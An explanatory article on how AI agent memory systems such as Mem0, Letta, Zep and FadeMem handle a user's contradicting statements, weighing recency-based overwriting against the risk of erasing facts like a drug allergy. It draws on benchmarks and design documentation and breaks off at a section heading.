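# Overwriting Older Facts with a User's Newest Statement in AI Agent Memory

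## What an agent remembers and what it means to overwrite it

Agent memory is a store, outside the language model, where an AI agent keeps information from past conversations for use in later ones. Personal assistants and health coaching agents use it to record where a person lives, what they are working on and what they cannot eat. Users eventually contradict a stored entry, because their circumstances have changed or because they misspoke. Many general-purpose systems resolve the contradiction in favour of the newest statement. Some overwrite the older entry, meaning they replace or delete it. Others keep it but mark it as out of date or rank it lower. These are all forms of recency preference, which is any rule that favours the newer of two conflicting statements.

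Overwriting an older fact with the user's newest statement suits a change of address, but it is much less clearly right when a patient who once reported a drug allergy mentions in passing that they have none.

### Why a model needs a store

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can base a reply on what it learned in training and on the text currently in front of it, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, from the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" and gives its size as up to one million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

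A large context window can hold a user's chat history only for a while. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0*, a paper on a memory system of that name, that larger windows only postpone the problem. Months of conversation outgrow any limit, and the useful line sits among thousands of irrelevant ones, as when a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions, then asks about dinner. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. In tests on conversations averaging only about 26,000 tokens, Chhikara and colleagues cut token costs by more than 90% by fetching selected memories instead of feeding in the whole conversation.

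Agents therefore keep memories in a separate store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines memory as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions". Agent memory is already in wide use. *Dreaming*, an OpenAI product announcement from June 2026, describes memory in ChatGPT as serving hundreds of millions of users over several years.

### One sentence on its way through the store

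Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant about bicycle repairs and adds, "I live in Bristol, so somewhere near the harbour would be ideal." *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens to such a sentence.

The first step is extraction, in which the system splits the conversation into segments and passes each one to a language model with a fixed instruction to pull out the facts worth keeping. The remark about the harbour becomes "User lives in Bristol". The system saves this entry, typically with a date and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

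In May the user asks which bakeries near home open on Sundays. Now comes retrieval: the system scores every stored entry for its similarity to the question and fetches the closest few. In symbols, for a question q and stored entries e, it returns

top-K of sim(e, q),

where sim is the similarity score and K is the number of entries to fetch. Sun and colleagues set K at no more than 25. The system places the fetched entries in the context window beside the question, and the model answers with bakeries in Bristol. The model itself has not changed at all. It has simply read a note.

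In June the user writes, "We've finally moved, Leeds is great, but I need a dentist." The system extracts "User lives in Leeds". The store now holds two entries about where the user lives, and both match a question about it roughly equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this situation with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, so the system needs something other than similarity to choose between entries.

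In the second example, the user says in March, "I'm allergic to penicillin, I came out in hives when I was small", and the agent saves "User is allergic to penicillin". In June, while planning a trip, the user says, "No, no allergies."

By this point, extraction has already removed some details. The entry about Leeds no longer includes the word "moved", and the entry about penicillin no longer mentions the hives or the childhood. Sun and colleagues found that stored facts had lost 14.5% more of the wording of correct answers than the original dialogue had. The missing details are often ones a later decision would need. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems often keep a statement's topic but lose its context, time and source.

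### Four reasons for a conflict

A user's new statement can differ from a stored one because the world changed, because the old entry was wrong, because the new statement is wrong, or because each is true under different conditions. What the agent's memory should contain afterwards is different in each case.

| Reason | "Lives in Bristol", then "lives in Leeds" | "Allergic to penicillin", then "no allergies" | What the store should hold |
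|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | The user moved in June | The allergy faded and a test confirmed it | The new entry as current, the old one as history |
| The old entry was wrong | Extraction took a sister's city for the user's | The childhood hives had another cause | The new entry, with the old one withdrawn |
| The new statement is wrong | The user was drafting a line for a character in a story | The user forgot the childhood reaction | The old entry, still in force |
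| Both hold | Weekdays in Leeds, weekends in Bristol | "No allergies" answered a question about food | Both, each with its condition |

Published classifications tend to leave out one of these cases. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish a newer state replacing an older one, a user correcting a stored error, and contradictory states that are valid in different contexts. They warn against collapsing the three into "a single newest-wins rule", but they omit the case where the user's new statement is false. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, include false new statements and preferences that depend on conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, but not cases where the old entry was the mistake.

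The difference between a changed world and a corrected error is much older than language models. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, used "update" for bringing a database into line with a world that has changed, as when a clerk raises Joe's salary by 5%, and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. Their best-known illustration, which Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through formally, is a badly lit room. Either a book or a magazine lies on the table, but not both, and an observer at the door cannot tell which. With b for "the book is on the table" and m for "the magazine is on the table", the observer knows

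(b ∧ ¬m) ∨ (¬b ∧ m).

Now the observer learns that the book is not on the table (¬b). This leads to different conclusions depending on why it is true. If the observer has simply taken a closer look, the magazine must be there, and the result is ¬b ∧ m. But if a robot had orders to move the book to the floor if it was on the table, the magazine may or may not be there, since a table that held only the book is now empty. Update is meant to handle each possible starting state separately, which leaves m open.

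Whether an old entry is outdated or was never true affects what an agent should do with everything that depends on it. If the user really moved, the assistant's suggestion of a Bristol dentist in April was sensible, and "lived in Bristol until June" is worth keeping. If the user never lived in Bristol, everything built on that entry should go too. Removing it all is difficult because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it.

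The rules that Aravanis lists for revision and those for update both accept the newest statement as an axiom, by requiring the result to include the new sentence. That is reasonable when a trusted clerk enters salaries, but the theory doesn't account for misstatements, which matter when the fact is an allergy.

### What the words leave out

A user who says "We've finally moved" states what changed, but people often only imply a change. Chao and colleagues built the benchmark *STALE* (2026) around statements that make an older one invalid without denying it. For one kind of test pair, their instructions require a new statement that doesn't name the changed attribute, refer to the old situation or contain an explicit negation. For example, a user whose memory entry says they live in Bristol might mention that the bus from the flat to Leeds station takes ten minutes. A system that relies on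 phrases like "no longer" to detect changes would miss this one.

An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake and store a temporary fact as a lasting one. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller who writes, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." If the agent stores Singapore as the user's location, it will keep suggesting places to eat there after the traveller has flown home, and the traveller may never say anything that contradicts the entry.

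"No allergies" is more ambiguous than either, because the words are identical in all four rows of the table. To tell the cases apart, an agent would need to know which question the user was answering, whether a doctor ran a test, and whether the user remembers having hives as a small child.

The kind of fact helps a little in deciding whether a new statement should replace an old one. Tao and colleagues treat residence, employment and health as changeable, and birthplace and schooling as fixed. If a user gives a second birthplace, one of the two statements is therefore false, but the conflict doesn't show which. An allergy doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it can change but an offhand remark is weak evidence that it has.

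The order of the statements also doesn't show which one is correct. In the test cases that Tao and colleagues built around false contradictions, the true statement always comes first, while in those built around real changes, the valid statement comes last. An agent that always kept the newest statement would in principle get every real change right and every false contradiction wrong, and one that always kept the oldest would do the reverse. The researchers could grade the answers because they had invented the users' lives, but a deployed agent has no record of the correct answers.

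Sometimes an agent's stored memories do not settle the user's request, because the context, the time or the reliability of a source is unknown. Yang and colleagues assembled 541 such cases. In 227 of them the sources disagree, as when the user's own account conflicts with an official record. A sensible agent would ask the user, or give an answer that covers both possibilities.

### What can happen to the older statement

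Deleting the older entry removes it from the store, and so does rewriting it in place, as when "Bristol" becomes "Leeds". If the entry recorded a penicillin allergy, the store no longer shows that the user ever reported one. A saved transcript or a backup might still contain the sentence about hives, but someone would have to know to look for it.

Invalidation keeps the entry and marks it as no longer current, often with a date, so removing the mark restores it. Before replacing an entry, a system has to judge whether the old and new statements concern the same fact. It can get this wrong, for example by filing a remark about a brother's move under the user's own address. Murshed notes that such false merges can be undone under invalidation, whereas overwriting destroys the earlier statement.

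Lower ranking changes nothing in the store. It acts at read time, when the system fetches entries to answer a question. One method takes the entries most similar to the question and puts the most recent of them first. Another, which Murshed also tested, adds a bonus for freshness to each entry's score:

score = sim + λ · d^age,

where λ sets the size of the bonus and d, a number below 1, makes it shrink as the entry ages. Take λ = 0.5 and d = 0.99 per day. A 90-day-old entry with a similarity of 0.80 scores about 1.00, and a day-old entry with a similarity of 0.75 scores about 1.25, so the newer one wins despite the poorer match. Changing the formula undoes the effect at once, because every entry is still there. In Murshed's test on 468 facts, the store held 995 statements with or without re-ranking by date. Overwriting with perfect matching left 468.

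If an agent keeps everything, the model may receive the current and outdated versions of a fact together. That is a nuisance when the fact is the user's city, but an older line about penicillin may be the only thing in the context window that could lead the agent to ask a question.

An old entry can also be restorable without having any influence on the agent's replies. Nguyen and colleagues describe a design that keeps every past version for auditing but leaves outdated ones out of normal retrieval unless someone requests them. Under such a design, a model drafting a reply about antibiotics sees only "User has no allergies", just as it would after a deletion. The old entry helps only if a person or another process retrieves it.

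### When the fact is medical

Users tend to notice quickly when an agent has stored the wrong city. They get a list of dentists 200 miles away and complain, and the agent uses that message to correct its memory. If the agent wrongly clears an allergy, the user may not complain until they take a drug they are allergic to.

In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (April 2026), Pugh, Yang and colleagues at Verily Health, a health technology company, observe that general-purpose memory systems treat the user's latest statement as ground truth. They call this "fundamentally unsafe" in health care and argue that a patient's report of having stopped a medication should trigger a structured clinical evaluation, "not a silent database update". In their view, a two-year-old medication list deserves less confidence than a recent one, but an allergy entry remains authoritative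 however old it is.

They do not conclude that the medical record is always right. Patients know their present condition but recall it imperfectly, and records are often out of date or incomplete. The study tested a way of checking patients' statements against records and did not count injuries, so the claim that letting the newest statement win is unsafe rests on reasoning about how memory systems work. That reasoning is still strong. The rule makes the right value current when the world has changed or the old entry was an error. When the new statement is the error, the rule replaces a true warning with a false reassurance, and nobody can tell from the words "no allergies" which of these has happened. Designers have to decide how much evidence a passing remark should need before it can override a recorded penicillin allergy.

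## How memory systems handle a contradiction

Designers usually make that decision in a few lines of code or in an instruction to a language model. Most had cases like the move from Bristol to Leeds in mind, so this section follows that example through each system. The same rule also applies to the penicillin entry, whether or not the designers planned for it.

### Mem0 in 2025: delete what the new fact contradicts

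Mem0 is a memory system that developers add to their agents, from a company of the same name. In the version Chhikara and colleagues published in April 2025, each new pair of messages, normally one from the user and one from the assistant, goes through two stages.

The first step is extraction. A language model receives the pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping. It might turn "We've finally moved, Leeds is great, but I need a dentist" into "User lives in Leeds" and "User needs a dentist".

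Then comes the update. For each candidate fact, the system fetches the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings and shows them to the model, which picks one of four operations. The published algorithm amounts to this:

```
for each new fact f:
    no stored memory resembles f    ->  ADD:     store f
    f contradicts a memory m        ->  DELETE:  remove m
    f adds detail to a memory m     ->  UPDATE:  replace m with f, if f is richer
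    otherwise                       ->  NOOP:    change nothing
```

The new fact about Leeds resembles "User lives in Bristol" and contradicts it, so the model chooses DELETE and the system removes the Bristol entry. As written, the algorithm's DELETE branch doesn't store the new fact, so the agent would have no city for the user until they mentioned Leeds again. A working system presumably adds the new fact as well.

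In the allergy example, the literal version deletes "User is allergic to penicillin" without replacing it, so a model drafting a reply about antibiotics would find no entry on allergies. If the system does add "User has no allergies", the model would read that instead. Either way, the warning is removed on the judgement of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers used for every step.

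Small differences in wording can change the outcome. If the extraction step writes "User moved from Bristol to Leeds in June", the model could reasonably treat that as added detail and choose UPDATE. The new sentence then replaces the old one but still records that the user used to live in Bristol.

The system can also miss the conflict. It compares the new fact with only ten memories, and a user who has talked a lot about Leeds may have ten entries that are closer to the new fact than the Bristol one is. Both cities then stay in the store. The prompt that Chhikara and colleagues used for answering test questions tells the model to "prioritize the most recent memory" when memories disagree, so recency can resolve a conflict when the system answers questions as well as when it stores facts.

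The same researchers also built a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph, in which entities such as people and cities are nodes connected by labelled links, as in (User, lives in, Bristol). When a new link conflicts with an existing one, a model decides whether the old link is obsolete. If it is, the system marks it invalid instead of deleting it. Chhikara and colleagues wanted the agent to be able to reason about time, for example when the user asks which dentist they saw before the move.

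### MemGPT and Letta: let the agent edit its own notes

In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) left contradictions to the agent itself, with no separate step to detect them. They modelled their design on how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Key facts about the user are kept in the working context, a fixed-size block of text within the context window. The model can change this block only by calling functions, and its instructions explain how to use them. When the user mentions the move to Leeds, the line about Bristol is already in the model's context, and the model decides whether to rewrite it.

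In the online lesson *Building agents with memory*, the instructor tells an agent that their name is Sarah, then writes, "My name is actually Bob." The agent calls a function that replaces "Sarah" with "Bob."

After the edit, the working context no longer mentions the old name or the old city. The original message still exists, because MemGPT stores every message and reply indefinitely in a database called recall storage. The agent can search that database at any time, but a line reading "Lives in Leeds" gives it little reason to do so.

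In free text, the model could write a more careful note, such as "Reported a penicillin allergy in March, hives as a child. Said 'no allergies' in June while planning a trip." Whether it does depends on the model and its instructions, and the block's fixed size makes long notes less likely.

Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, later refined the editing functions. The tool for updating outdated information, which Letta's *Base tools* lists as `memory_replace`, requires the agent to quote the old text exactly, so the agent has the old line in view when it removes it. Another tool, `memory_rethink`, rewrites a whole block, and Letta recommends it for condensing cluttered notes. Such a rewrite could drop a line about an allergy even though nobody had contradicted it.

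Letta has since moved its agents' memory into ordinary text files, an arrangement it contrasts with the earlier "MemGPT-style memory tools" in *Context Repositories*. The files are kept in git, the version-control system programmers use to track changes to code. According to Letta's *MemFS* page, all Letta agents now work this way and git records every edit. To record the user's move, the agent changes "Bristol" to "Leeds" in the file about the user and saves the change with a short message describing it. Users of the web app can browse these changes and compare versions, according to Letta's *Memory & dreaming* page.

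Git makes the edit easy to undo, since one command can recover the old line. But until someone does, Letta loads the current version of the main memory files into the model's instructions on every turn, in which the user lives in Leeds and has no allergies.

### Zep: record when a fact held

Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, a program that maintains a graph of facts much like Mem0's. Zep gives every fact four dates (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025): when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it invalid. Database designers call this a bi-temporal model.

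Suppose the user writes on 15 June, "We moved to Leeds two weeks ago." The system knows when the user sent the message, so it can turn "two weeks ago" into 1 June. A model then compares the new fact with related ones already in the graph and looks for contradictions that overlap in time. Living in Bristol with no end date overlaps with living in Leeds from 1 June, so the system ends the Bristol fact on the day the Leeds fact begins. If the system takes the date of the March message as the start of the Bristol fact, the graph now holds:

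| | Lives in Bristol | Lives in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| True from | 10 March | 1 June |
| True until | 1 June | (open) |
| Recorded on | 10 March | 15 June |
| Marked invalid on | 15 June | (open) |

With both pairs of dates, the agent can determine where the user lived on 5 June (Leeds) and which city it had on file that day (Bristol). Recommending a Bristol bakery that day was therefore a mistake, but a reasonable one given what the agent had been told.

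Zep also keeps the original messages and links each fact to the message it came from. These links record the fact's provenance, meaning who stated it, when, and on what evidence. In the allergy example, someone could follow the link from "User is allergic to penicillin" back to the sentence about childhood hives. Rasmussen and colleagues did not test these links in their experiments.

When two facts conflict, Zep "consistently prioritizes new information", where new means most recently received. If the system extracts "no allergies" as a fact on 20 June and judges that it contradicts the penicillin entry, it gives the allergy an end date of 20 June. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) credits this approach with "maintaining a faithful history of state changes". That is true for the address, but if the user forgot the childhood reaction, the graph now falsely records that the allergy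 ended on the day a trip was planned.

The system could use the four dates to represent a correction properly, marking a mistaken entry invalid in the store without claiming that anything in the world ended on a particular day. Database theory calls this kind of correction a revision and a change in the world an update, and two timelines are a natural way to express the difference. Under the rule that Rasmussen and colleagues describe, however, the system treats every contradiction as a change in the world.

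Zep gives the answering model more information than deletion does, because the text it passes to the model lists each retrieved fact with its date range. If the search returns the old entry, that text shows that the user was allergic to penicillin from March to June, which is odd enough that it might prompt a careful model to ask about it.

Zep's graph takes time to build. Chhikara and colleagues, who were comparing Zep with their own product, found that searches often failed right after memories were added, but the same searches worked considerably better some hours later. During such a delay, a user who has just announced a move away from Bristol might still get suggestions for that city.

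### FadeMem: weaken the older entry

*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's memory on the gradual way people forget. Each entry has a strength between 0 and 1 that declines with time and recovers somewhat whenever the agent uses the entry. The system removes an entry when its strength falls below a threshold or the entry goes unused for too long.

For each new memory, the system finds similar ones, and a model sorts each pair into compatible, contradictory, or one containing the other. If the two contradict each other, the system weakens the older one:

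v′ = v · exp(−ρ · min(Δ/W, 1)).

Here v is the older entry's strength before the contradiction and v′ is its strength afterwards. Δ is the number of days between the two statements, W is the gap beyond which the effect stops growing, and ρ sets how large the effect can get.

With invented values of ρ = 2 and W = 180 days, a strength of 0.80 for the Bristol entry drops to about 0.29 if the user mentions Leeds 90 days later, because the exponent is −2 × 0.5 = −1. The strength would stay at almost exactly 0.80 if the user contradicted the entry within an hour, and would fall to about 0.11 if the entry were two years old.

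FadeMem weakens an older statement more when there is a longer gap between it and the newer statement that contradicts it. This makes sense for an address, because a person could easily move within two years. For allergies, it does the opposite of what Pugh and colleagues' standard calls for, because it weakens a long-standing entry the most.

Ordinary fading adds to the problem. In Wei and colleagues' system, important entries fade more slowly. The system computes importance from how well an entry fits the recent conversation, how often the agent uses it, and how new it is. A penicillin allergy that nobody has mentioned for a year scores low on all three, although it may matter more than anything else in the store. An entry with zero importance loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and about 5 days in the short-term layer. In a 30-day simulation, the system kept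 82% of the facts the researchers classed as critical, a class that included users' preferences and constraints.

A contradiction in FadeMem can therefore lead to deletion with a delay. Until the system removes the entry, further use can strengthen it again.

### Mem0 in 2026: only add

In April 2026 Mem0 replaced the four operations with a version that only adds memories. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company wrote that in the old update step, "overwrites sometimes erased key information from the original fact" and deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and an agent that remembers both cities can work out that "your old neighborhood" refers to New York.

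Mem0 still fetches ten related memories when new messages arrive, but now only to help the model avoid duplicates. A single call to the model lists the new facts, and the system discards exact copies and stores the rest. It adds "User lives in Leeds" alongside "User lives in Bristol" and leaves the Bristol entry unchanged. Dropping the second call cut typical extraction time from about two seconds to one. Mem0's scores on standard memory tests also rose sharply, though the company changed its search method in the same release.

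The contradiction is still there, and something has to resolve it when the user asks for a bakery near home. Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide says that "the most relevant, current information surfaces first", but the ranking it describes scores entries on similarity of meaning, shared keywords, and shared names of people, places and things, not on date. Murshed's test of plain similarity search suggests that such a ranking will often favour the wrong city. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, from another vendor, points out that resolving conflicts at read time works only if the ranking can place the current fact above the stale one. Otherwise the answering model has to work out which fact is current from the entries themselves, which is much easier with "User moved to Leeds from Bristol in June" than with "User lives in Leeds".

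Mem0 has added two features to its hosted service that take time into account. According to its release notes, one improves the ranking for questions with phrases such as "last week" or "right now". The other is an optional setting called Memory Decay, which multiplies scores by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5 so that recently used memories rank higher. This setting depends on when a memory was last used, not when the user stated it. If the agent keeps giving directions around Bristol, the Bristol entry continues to rank high, while an allergy that never comes up falls in the ranking.

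An entry can remain in the store but never reach the model. Mem0's project description reports test scores with 200 retrieved memories per question, but by default the open-source version returns 20 and the hosted service 10. The store also keeps growing, because nothing consolidates it. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups for developers with a hard limit on the number of memories. Setting one expiry date for everything would bring back deletion, even for facts that nothing has contradicted.

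*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several other recent designs that have also moved away from deletion. APEX-MEM only adds to its stored information and works out what has changed when a question comes in. MemStrata keeps two timelines, as Zep does, but retires old facts by a fixed procedure. TOKI resolves the contradiction and keeps the rejected fact in an audit record.

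### Cleaning up in the background

An add-only store accumulates memories that duplicate or contradict others. Mem0 reports that half of its active customer projects hold at least a few hundred such memories. It has since introduced a feature called Dream to deal with them.

According to Mem0's *Dream* announcement, when a new memory clearly replaces an old one, the system labels the old one superseded and adds a pointer to its replacement. If the case is ambiguous, it does nothing. In an example from Mem0's documentation, a user sells a Subaru and buys a Tesla. An ordinary search then returns both cars, with the Subaru labelled as superseded. With the `latest_only` option set, the search returns only the Tesla. Mem0 recommends this option to developers who want "the cleanest possible snapshot of the user right now", but it would also hide a superseded allergy.

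Dream can still miss a conflict because Mem0 makes these decisions while storing the new memory, when the system has only a handful of related ones to compare it with. In the company's own example, a user moves from Tokyo to Osaka, the old entry isn't among the related memories, and both cities stay active. Developers can exempt particular memories from Dream, which would be a sensible precaution for an allergy, but someone has to remember to set the exemption.

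Anthropic's "dreaming", a process with almost the same name, follows a blunter rule. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, it merges duplicate entries in an agent's memory and replaces stale or contradicted ones "with the latest value". These duplicates and contradictions build up as the agent writes to its memory while it works. A dream reads the memory store together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new version of the store. Anthropic launched dreaming in May 2026 as a research preview for developers who build agents on its platform, and announced it in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

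After a dream, the new store would therefore contain Leeds but not Bristol. For the allergy, the latest value is "no allergies". The transcripts could help here, because the model can see that the user was planning a trip at the time and had earlier described hives. It is unclear whether the model would use that context to depart from the general rule.

Anthropic gives developers two ways to undo an overwrite. A dream never modifies the store it started from, so a developer can compare the new version with the original and discard the new one. Every change to a memory also creates a permanent version of it, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory* guide, so developers can restore an earlier state. Both methods depend on a developer noticing that one line about penicillin has changed, possibly among hundreds of harmless edits.

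These tools are for developers and don't show how the Claude app treats ordinary users' memories. OpenAI's announcement about memory in ChatGPT, also called *Dreaming*, gives the example of the traveller in Singapore, which a rule for conflicting statements wouldn't catch.

### Do general-purpose systems really overwrite?

Critics often describe agent memory as a place where new statements overwrite old ones. The designs vary more than that.

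| System | What happens to "lives in Bristol" | Where recency enters | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | The system deletes it | When writing, and again in the prompt for answering | Not from the store the algorithm describes |
| Mem0 graph version, 2025 | The system marks it invalid | When writing, if a model judges the old link obsolete | Yes |
| MemGPT | The agent replaces it in its notes, and the old message stays in a database | In the agent's own judgement | Yes, by searching old messages |
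| Letta, current | The agent edits the file, and git keeps the old version | In the agent's own judgement | Yes, from the file's history |
| Zep | The system gives it an end date | When writing, by a fixed preference for new information | Yes |
| FadeMem | The system weakens it and may later remove it | When writing, more strongly the older the entry, and in ordinary fading | Only until removal |
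| Mem0, April 2026 | It stays as it was | When reading, through ranking and the model's judgement | Nothing to undo |
| Mem0 with Dream | The system labels it superseded | When writing, plus an optional filter when reading | Yes |
| Anthropic's dreams | The new store leaves it out, and the original store keeps it | During the clean-up, through a preference for the latest value | Yes, from the original store or an earlier version |

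Only the 2025 version of Mem0 clearly overwrites in the strict sense, and the company dropped the approach after a year. FadeMem has the same effect later, if the weakened entry fades out. MemGPT, Letta and Anthropic's dreams replace the text the model normally reads but keep the earlier wording elsewhere.

Pugh and colleagues made a different complaint, that general-purpose systems take the user's latest statement as the truth. This applies to far more of the entries in the table. Zep keeps everything but always prefers new information. Mem0's Dream is more cautious and acts only on clear replacements, but when it does act, it also favors the newer memory. The closest to an exception is Mem0's add-only store without Dream, which has no rule for choosing between the two statements, so the outcome depends on how the results are ranked and which model reads them.

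When a memory system still returns the old statement, a cautious model can take it into account. Zep and Mem0's default search can still return "allergic to penicillin", labelled as past, alongside "no allergies". Both systems base that label on the newer statement, so the label may be wrong. Zep's rule, FadeMem's formula and Mem0's 2025 algorithm also don't account for the type of fact, so they treat a drug allergy the same way as a change of address.

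## What preferring the newest statement gains

Most entries in an agent's memory record everyday facts rather than medical ones like a penicillin allergy. They cover where the user lives, what they are working on, what they like to eat and what they plan to do next. The newest statement of such a fact is usually the right one, and several researchers have measured how much worse an agent's answers get when outdated versions stay in its memory.

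### Why the newest statement is usually right

Users are the authority on their own preferences and plans. No outside record shows whether a user still likes aisle seats, and a trip to Lisbon in May stops being the plan as soon as the user says they would rather go in June. The agent has nothing to check these statements against, so it should accept the newest one.

An address is a little different, because the user can misspeak or the agent can misread a remark. The newest statement is still more likely to be right as long as real moves are more common than these errors. Suppose an agent knows the addresses of 100 users. Ten of them move within a year and say so, and one of the other 90 says something that only sounds like a move. The agent sees 11 contradictions, and the newest statement is right in ten of them. This argument doesn't apply to birthplaces, because they never change.

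Wrongly accepting a new address also does little harm, because users soon notice and the rule makes their correction take effect at once. An agent that favors older facts will keep using the old address even after the user corrects it, so the user has to repeat the correction in one conversation after another. This was a common problem until recently. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT successfully updated outdated context 75.1% of the time in 2026, up from 9.4% in 2024.

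### How outdated entries spoil an answer

Murshed used StaleBench to measure how much outdated entries harm an agent's answers. Its 892 facts come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and cover 2010 to 2020. Each fact, such as an athlete's team, a politician's office or a company's owner, changed at least once. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 facts and reported results on the other 468.

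Each method receives the statements in chronological order, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", then must answer which team Sagan rides for now. Keyword search put an outdated statement first for 59% of the questions, compared with 53% for similarity search.

The simplest repair is to put the later of the two most similar entries first. This raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46% to 93%, but the older version remained one place below. Researchers call it contamination when the model receives both a current and an outdated version of the same fact. Sorting left the share of questions with contamination in the top five entries unchanged at 97%. Overwriting removes the older version altogether and roughly halves the size of the store.

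Murshed then tested whether contamination affects the answers by giving the top five entries to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6. Some facts about public figures were in the models' training data, but without any entries the models answered only 9% and 24% of the questions correctly.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Contamination in the top five | Correct answers, no dates shown (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers, dates shown (Qwen / GLM) |
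|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Similarity search, top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Overwriting, matched on the full name | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% / 97.4% | 97.9% / 97.0% |
| Overwriting, perfect matching | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% / 98.1% | 98.5% / 97.4% |

When the models saw the entries without dates, sorting the entries by date made Qwen's answers worse, even though the right entry was nearly always at the top. GLM-4.6's answers improved only slightly. Qwen's decline was partly due to the order in which it read the entries. When Murshed reversed that order, sorting by date raised Qwen's score by 14 points instead of lowering it by 23.

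A more controlled comparison used two methods that returned the same top entry for all 468 questions. One kept all the old versions and the other overwrote them. Qwen answered 33% of the questions correctly with the method that kept old versions and 98% with the one that overwrote them. GLM-4.6 answered 68% and 98% correctly. Only the entries in second to fifth place differed, so the older versions must have caused the gap.

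### What dates can do instead

The gap almost closes when the model can see the year of each statement. In the controlled comparison, Qwen then scored 98% with or without the old versions, while GLM-4.6 scored 96% with them and 97% without them. An agent can therefore keep the older statement and still answer nearly as well as one that deletes it, if the dates are correct and the software passes them to the model.

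Overwriting relies on a different signal, the order in which statements arrive. If a user who has moved to Leeds imports old chats that mention living in Bristol, a system that always keeps the last arrival would record Bristol as the user's current home. Murshed simulated this by delivering the final versions of some facts before the versions they replaced. When a quarter of the facts arrived in the wrong order, the share of questions with the current version ranked first fell from 97% to 73% under overwriting. Once the current version was overwritten, the model had only the outdated statement, with no sign of a conflict in its context. Replacing an entry only when the new statement has a later date avoided the problem completely.

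Sorting by date works less well for facts that change often. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, sorting the top two entries by date put the current version first only 53% of the time, because the newest statement was often not among those two. Overwriting with perfect matching did so 96% of the time.

Another option is to write the history into the new entry, as in "Lives in Leeds, previously Bristol". Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested this with invented users whose lives changed over several weeks. A system that worked this way correctly answered all 42 questions about current values and 79 of 81 about earlier ones. A graph that returned old entries as separate facts got 72 of those 81 right, which Spencer attributes to outdated values re-entering the answering model's context. The systems also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an agent can remember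 the past without presenting two conflicting facts.

### Recognising that two sentences concern one fact

*MEMOIR* (2026) includes a typical prompt for deciding whether a new statement should replace an old one. A language model labels the newer entry as superseding the older only if both concern the same fact and the older one is out of date. If both can be true at once, it labels them independent.

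The basic form of StaleBench makes matching easy because every statement contains its subject's full name. But people introduce somebody as "Marcelo Ebrard" and then say "Ebrard". Murshed therefore reran the test with short names in the later statements, wherever a suitable one existed, and compared several ways of matching them.

| How the system matches statements before overwriting | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names |
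|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar embeddings | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Judgement of a language model (GLM-4.6) | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling, checked against a list of full names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of full names and all their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Embedding similarity, the usual method in memory systems built on vector search, lost about 35 points. The language model mostly erred by leaving statements about the same fact in separate entries, even though the right candidate was among the four it was given in 86% of cases. It had no list of names, so comparing it with the last three rows isn't fair.

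Perfect matching also scored lower, but for a different reason. The system correctly kept only the newest sentence, but a search for "Marcelo Ebrard" sometimes missed it because the name appeared there as "Ebrard". Applying the name matching to the question as well raised the spelling method's score from 71% to 83% and the score for the full list of short forms from 78% to 91%.

Storing two versions of the same fact separately is a recoverable mistake, because both are still in the store. Merging two different facts is worse, because overwriting can then delete a true statement. With embedding similarity, the number of entries that mixed up different facts rose from 40 to 98 when the names got shorter, and each of those entries could have lost a true statement under overwriting. Invalidation avoids that loss, and it was just as accurate as overwriting when the matching was good.

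Spencer came across a false merge of this sort. The system had filed a permanent allergy under the user's general state of health, and when the user later caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold. The user's statements were true and consistent, but the system treated the two conditions as successive values of one fact.

### Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem on the same facts

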